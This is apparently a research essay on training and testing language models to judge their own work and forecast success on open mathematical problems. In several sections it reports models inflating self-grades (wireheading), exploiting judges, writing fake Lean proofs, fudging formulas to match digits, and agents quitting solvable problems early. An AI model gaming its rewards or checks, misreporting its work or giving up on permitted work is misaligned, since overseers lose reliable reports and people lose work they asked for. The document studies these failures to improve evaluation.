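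*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models only to check their own solutions. These models solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better. Developers may therefore be able to spend training time on self-assessment without losing much problem-solving ability.

### When a self-grade becomes the reward

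In DeepSeekMath-V2, a high self-score pays only if the checker agrees. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens without that condition. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of success instead of succeeding. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarizing news articles. Each model trained under three conditions:

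- **Control:** the model did the task, and the reward came from an outside measure.
- **Honest:** the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade for itself was the reward.

A model in the last condition can always earn the maximum by giving itself a perfect grade, whatever it has written. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's grades for itself rose to about 0.95 while its measured performance stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and performance reached 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. An agent can also do useful work while exaggerating how good it is. Mistral-7B still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

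The "honest" condition also left a gap of about 0.55 on summaries, so removing the incentive to exaggerate did not produce accurate grades. Part of that gap may come from the measure, which counts word overlap with a reference summary and gives many good summaries low scores. The difference between the two self-grading conditions is more reliable, because both conditions used the same measure and the same prompt.

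These were small models that had to learn only one simple trick. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developer releases it.

### Exploiting a learned judge

A separate judge prevents the model from setting its own reward, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's errors. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected claim loses c points, submitting a proof that the model can identify as false has a positive expected reward when the chance of acceptance is above c/(1 + c). With a 1-point penalty, a 60% chance is enough. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) therefore ranks learned judges below checks that a program can carry out.

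*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on medical and science questions. The researchers trained a model with one of two judges and used a panel of stronger models as a reference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time. When it was the judge, its reward rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the two scores rose together. Even then, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied during training.

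Agreement between two judges doesn't rule out a shared mistake. At the 2026 Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' internal judges scored the submitted proofs at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from the two problems the system failed to solve, for which both sets of models gave too much credit.

Even a reward based on Lean can have loopholes. The first version of the reward for *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) allowed extra commands and definitions around a proof, and the model learned to write fake proofs that passed. After the researchers added a stricter check and resumed training from an earlier point, the cheating largely stopped. They could repair the reward because they could state exactly what a valid proof may contain, but nobody can write equally exact rules for a sound research direction.

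### Why the training may not transfer to open problems

All the calibration methods above need outcomes, which come slowly in research. Hathidara trained the household agent for 120 rounds of 24 attempts each. If each attempt took 14 hours, the average in the open-problem runs by Lee and colleagues, 120 rounds would take 70 days even if all the attempts in a round ran at once. For many open problems, no outcome would arrive in that time.

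Rare success also makes the training signal weak. Compared with always stating the base rate, predicting every outcome perfectly would improve a model's Brier score by 0.25 on tasks it solves half the time, but by only 0.02 on problems it solves 2% of the time. Training would quickly teach the model to state very low probabilities, but would give it little reward for recognizing the rare success.

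Training on a checker's verdicts would provide more labels, but the model would learn to predict those verdicts rather than whether the proofs are right. In the earlier example with 1,000 proofs, only 20 were right, but the checker accepted 67. A model perfectly calibrated to those verdicts would assign proofs an average 6.7% chance of being right, more than three times the true rate of 2%. It would be most overconfident about wrong proofs that the checker accepts.

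Researchers have begun to train agents on longer research tasks, mainly to improve the work itself. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained agents on searches with more than 75 rounds of tool use and found that the agents made poor use of these long and expensive runs early in training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) trained a model on long command-line tasks, then gave it four research problems with up to 12 hours for each. The model could stop early and did not see its results on the hidden test while it worked. This setup is close to one in which an agent has to judge its own progress, but the model had only one run per problem, so the experiment can't establish whether training improved its decisions about when to stop.

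*RubricEM* (2026) has a judge score each stage of an agent's work on a long research report, rather than waiting for a final outcome. It combines these scores with later results, so an early decision also gets credit for the work it makes possible. But on an open problem, the later results may never come, and the judge would have to recognize progress without them. The judge might reward twenty pages of tidy definitions and undervalue a short test that rules out a natural but hopeless approach.

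## Measuring self-assessment on problems nobody has solved

A developer who has trained an agent to judge its own work still has to test those judgments on open problems. How hard this is depends on what the agent is judging. The developer may have to wait decades to grade a prediction about whether a conjecture is true. But if the agent predicts whether it will submit a proof that Lean accepts before it has spent $300, the developer can grade that prediction as soon as the run ends, even if the conjecture is still open. It is much harder to grade an estimate of how close a failed run came to a proof.

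### Four ways to get an answer

The simplest method is to record an agent's forecasts and wait for someone to settle the problem. The wait can now be short. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and that people or AI systems answered during the year. Four of them were on the paper's own list of open problems until they were solved while the work was under way. But the problems solved first are probably the easier ones, so the first forecasts scored are not a representative sample. A solution also shows only whether the conjecture was true, not whether an approach the agent abandoned would have worked.

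A faster method uses problems that someone has solved but not published, as in First Proof and the shadow evaluations. But few such problems are available. They are also all solvable, so an agent that always assumes a solution exists is never wrong about that.

Researchers can also withhold a known discovery, as InnovationEval did with a training method. The 110 questions in *OpenFrontiers* serve the same purpose for mathematics, but it is hard to be sure that a model has never seen the solutions. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the questions. Yao and colleagues therefore also count results without the problems that a developer's own models had solved, or whose solutions appeared before a model's training data ended. Of the 40 solved problems in their main test, this left 30 for Anthropic's model and 15 for OpenAI's. Models with internet access can also look up the solutions.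 GPT-6.1-sol solved 27 of the 40 problems with internet access and 7 without it. Across all models, 167 of the 181 solutions found with live internet access came from attempts that had fetched a published solution.

Finally, an experimenter can plant a flaw or a dead end, such as a false lemma in the agent's notes, and see whether the agent's forecast falls. This method can produce any number of test cases, and the experimenter knows when the forecast should change. A planted flaw may be easier for the agent to notice than one it made itself, since models tend to accept their own errors. The test also needs unaltered runs, because otherwise an agent whose forecasts always fall would get a perfect score.

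### What three benchmarks can grade

Researchers could use FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures that agents must prove or disprove in Lean, to check a forecast of success on an open problem within days. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each agent up to 72 hours and a tool that showed its remaining time and budget, but they report no forecasts by the agents. The benchmark also doesn't show when an agent would choose to stop, because the scaffold kept each one working until it succeeded or reached a limit. All 66 of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts used up the budget.

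Adamczewski and Bloom later gave the same model more attempts. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. On 56 other conjectures, all 172 completed attempts failed. These success rates are only rough because the budgets and scaffolds varied, but a good forecaster should have given the first two conjectures far higher chances than the rest.

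*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems that ask for a formula or an object instead of a proof. Ten already have solutions, so researchers can compare models on solved problems. A program compares a proposed formula with a numerical value to as many as 20 digits. A match is strong evidence for the formula but doesn't prove it.

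For some problems, the program can also measure partial progress. One such problem is to arrange 128 thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the best known area from 0.1148 to 0.1091. An agent working on this problem could forecast whether it will get below 0.112 in the next two hours, and the program could grade the forecast.

HorizonMath gives models no way to submit doubts with their answers. In one trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and then submitted a guess. The guess was wrong, as the model predicted, and it scored the same as a confident wrong answer. Other answers matched the digits by breaking the rules. One rejected formula included an unexplained term, π/104, apparently to make the number fit. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, produced 50 numerical matches using forbidden methods. Because the model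 gave no forecast, it is unclear whether it believed these were real solutions.

*OpenFrontiers* gives the best evidence on when agents stop working. Yao and colleagues gave each agent three hours per problem and first let it stop at any time. In a separate set of attempts, they resumed the session each time the agent stopped early, told it how much time was left, and suggested further work. The table shows the results without internet access. The times are medians over 50 problems, and the solution counts are out of the 40 problems with known answers.

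| Model | Time used when free to stop | Solved when free to stop | Solved when resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 minutes | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The three models that stopped earliest solved 2 of 120 problems when they could stop and 13 of 120 when resumed. Separate attempts also differ by chance, as GLM-5.3's drop from two to none shows, and most of the study's successes came from the same three problems. Still, the models that stopped earliest evidently gave up on some problems they could have solved.

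It is less clear why the agents stop. Yao and colleagues logged whether each attempt ended because the agent stopped, stalled, submitted a proof or ran out of time, but they report no forecasts. An agent that stops after 20 seconds may have judged the problem hopeless, or it may have learned to keep its work short. When resumed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 stalled on 41 of the 50 problems, repeating that no progress was possible. That is at least a stated judgment, but nobody knows how many of the 41 it could have solved.

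### What two successes in 68 can show

Adding forecasts to these benchmarks would quickly expose extreme overconfidence. An agent that forecast a 70% chance of success on each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős and solved two would clearly be overconfident. Smaller errors are much harder to detect because successes are rare.

Four models solved none of the conjectures. If a model had a 4.3% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, it would still fail on all 68 with probability

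(1 − 0.043)⁶⁸ ≈ 5%

A score of zero is therefore consistent with a true success rate of about 4%. If the model forecast a 3% chance of success each time, that may have been too high or almost exactly right.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes aren't much more informative. The usual 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0.4% to 10%. If a forecast of 1% for every conjecture were correct, there would be at least two successes 15% of the time. If a forecast of 8% were correct, there would be two or fewer about 8% of the time. Two successes are therefore not surprising enough to reject either forecast, although one is eight times the other.

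Discrimination is no easier to measure, because with two successes and 66 failures, a forecaster that ranked the conjectures at random would reach an AUROC of at least 0.80 about 9% of the time. The 132 success-failure pairs make the sample look larger than it is, since every pair contains one of the two successes.

A few repeated attempts at a conjecture give only a rough estimate of the agent's chance of solving it. After three failures, the success rate could still be as high as 63%, since an agent with that rate would fail three times in a row 5% of the time. The 172 failed attempts show that the average success rate across those 56 conjectures is low, but they can't identify the few where the agent might have had a reasonable chance.

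### Restarting from a saved point

Rollouts can test a forecast directly. If an experimenter restarts an agent 20 times from one saved point and 6 of the rollouts succeed, the estimated chance of success is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 10 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so an agent that forecast 80% at that point was almost certainly overconfident, but one that forecast 45% may not have been.

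Measuring progress between two points takes more rollouts, because both estimates are uncertain. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% at twice the standard error, an experimenter would need about 180 rollouts from each point. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues could run 24,000 continuations per model because each was only the rest of a solution to a school or contest problem.

Research agents cost far more to rerun. Suppose an experimenter ran 20 rollouts on each FrontierMath Erdős problem from each of four points: the start, and after a quarter, half and three quarters of the $300 budget had been spent. This would cost up to $15,000 per problem, or about $1 million for all 68. A single attempt at every problem cost roughly $20,000.

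*RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots, limits the number of continuations by running four from each point and expanding to 16 only where the result is close to the decision threshold. It also uses a cautious estimate, lower than the raw success rate, so that a few lucky continuations don't make a hopeless situation look recoverable.

The restarted agent must also face the same situation as the original. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, saves the files and the agent's context at the end of the same turn and gives each continuation its own copy. It forbids background programs, so nothing important is running when it saves. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the files and the transcript but not running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) can also restore a running browser, but warns that outside services may behave differently afterward. A research agent with a training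 job on a rented GPU and a live internet connection would be hard to restore exactly.

Rollouts can reveal things that model judges miss. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used them to find points in failed runs where starting over with the remaining budget was better than continuing. Starting over at those points raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Starting over where one of four model judges flagged a failure lowered it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest judges also flagged eight of ten successful runs. The comparison is biased toward rollouts because it assumes they would never interrupt a run that was about to succeed. Even so, the judges' plausible accounts of where runs went wrong were evidently a poor guide to when to start over.

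The method fails when no rollout succeeds. Twenty failures are compatible with any true chance of success from zero to about 14%. Suppose a clever lemma raises an agent's chance of proving a theorem from 0.1% to 5%. Mathematicians might consider this fiftyfold improvement a breakthrough, but 20 rollouts started after the lemma would all fail 36% of the time. On the hardest problems, the experimenter would see no successes before or after the lemma.

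Rollouts can be given a nearer goal, such as proving one lemma or getting an area below 0.112. This produces more successes, but they measure progress toward the whole solution only if the nearer goal leads to that solution.

### The drift test

Another test needs neither a solution nor a restart. A well-calibrated forecaster's average forecast, taken over many problems, should not rise or fall predictably during the work. For a single attempt,

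expected later forecast, given what the agent knows now = forecast now

Suppose an agent gives itself a 30% chance of success before an experiment. It thinks the experiment has a one-in-three chance of going well. If the experiment goes well, the agent would raise its forecast to 60%, and otherwise it would lower it to 15%. The average of the later forecasts is ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15%, or 30%, the same as its original forecast. If an agent expected its forecast to rise on average, it should have raised it already.

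A steady rise or fall in the average forecast across many problems therefore reveals an error without an answer key. The same attempts have only one overall success rate, so two different averages can't both match it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 64% before the coding tasks and 17% three quarters of the way through, so at least one average was wrong by 23 points or more. The test can't show which average was further off. Here it was the first, since the true success rate was 27%.

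Averages can hide a different kind of drift. Suppose half of an agent's forecasts rise from 70% to 80% and the other half fall from 30% to 20%. The average stays at 50%, but anyone who knows the first forecast can predict the direction of the change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this by fitting a line to the changes:

change in belief = slope × first belief + constant

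The slope should be zero. In this example it is 0.5, because beliefs that start 40 points apart change by amounts that differ by 20 points. A positive slope means the model tends to become more certain of whatever it already believed.

He and colleagues applied the test to six models reasoning about future events, debatable opinions, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On questions about future events, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores, which suggests the test detects something that harms accuracy. They could not show the same link for paper decisions, perhaps because those decisions are noisy. Another model estimated each model's beliefs by reading its reasoning. The study covered only internal reasoning, so it doesn't show how agents respond to results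 from their own experiments.

Passing either version of the test doesn't prove that forecasts are accurate. An agent that forecasts 70% at every stage passes both perfectly, even if it solves 2% of its problems. A model can also settle into a stable preference for a wrong answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The average probabilities it gave the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. Kim and colleagues note that this stability is necessary but not sufficient for coherent beliefs.

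An honest forecaster can also appear to fail the test. Suppose the forecasts for 100 attempts all start at 30%. Half the attempts reach a dead end and stop with forecasts of 10%, while the forecasts for the others rise to 50%. The average over all the attempts is still 30%, but the average over those still running is 50%. The test must therefore keep the last forecast from every attempt that ends early. It also needs many different problems, because twenty runs on one conjecture may all turn up the same useful fact, and their forecasts would then rise together for good reason.

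A related check is to compare forecasts made at the same time. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and FrontierMath Erdős includes a separate conjecture for each. Unless the answer depends on the axioms of set theory, an agent's probabilities for the three should add up to 100%, so any other total shows an error even though nobody knows the answer.

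### A proposed protocol

These methods have different weaknesses, so a practical test would combine them. The protocol below is a proposal, not an established method.

1. **Mix the problems.** The test includes open problems with a reliable checker, recent discoveries that the model has not seen, and tasks with a planted flaw or no solution. The agent doesn't know which kind it has. The problems with known outcomes provide enough successes and failures to measure calibration, and the open ones show whether forecasts behave differently there.
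2. **Ask for forecasts at fixed times.** The agent states its chance of success at the start, at each quarter of the budget, and whenever it wants to stop. Each forecast names the event exactly, such as "Lean will accept a proof within the remaining $150". The scaffold puts the question to a copy of the session, so that answering doesn't change the work, and saves the reply where the agent can't edit it.
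3. **Collect smaller claims that someone can check soon.** At each of these times, the agent gives probabilities for a few intermediate results, such as whether a lemma holds in all cases up to a certain size or whether a method beats its baseline on five new seeds. A person or another system chooses some of the claims, because an agent could otherwise choose only easy ones.
4. **Compare the agent with outside experts.** Experts read the same record without seeing the agent's forecasts and give their own. The comparison uses the Brier score on claims that have since been settled. On unsettled claims, a disagreement is a reason to investigate, not proof that the agent is wrong.
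5. **Record what the agent does next.** When an agent wants to stop or change direction, it first states its forecast and its reason. The experimenter then chooses some of the stopped attempts at random and resumes them with the budget that remains.

The smaller claims help make up for the shortage of successes. Three claims at each of four times on 60 problems would give 720 outcomes, though these would provide less information than 720 independent ones because claims from the same run are related. An agent may also be well calibrated about lemmas but badly overconfident about the theorem, so forecasts for the whole problem are still needed.

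Resuming stopped attempts shows whether agents misjudged their chances or judged them well but stopped anyway. Suppose agents stop 100 attempts, giving further work an average 2% chance of success, and 12 succeed when the experimenter resumes them. The agents underestimated their chances. If their average forecast had been 12%, it would have been right, and the experimenter would need to ask why they stopped. Stopping might still have been sensible if the remaining budget was more useful elsewhere, so the agents also need to know the value of a solution and how much of the budget continuing would use.

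The budget figures also have to be right. Adamczewski and Bloom's tool used a lower price than GPT-6 Astra's real one, so when the model had spent $300, the display showed about $140 still available. A forecast of success "within the remaining budget" would then have included money the agent didn't have.

Expert time would limit the size of such a test, since Barkan and colleagues found human forecasts too expensive even for coding tasks. Experts could read a random sample of the records, and the experimenter could run rollouts only from the few points where the agent and the experts disagree most. The drift test takes almost no extra work once the forecasts exist, but it would be much less useful if developers used it as a training reward, because an agent can pass it by making one forecast at the start and never changing it.
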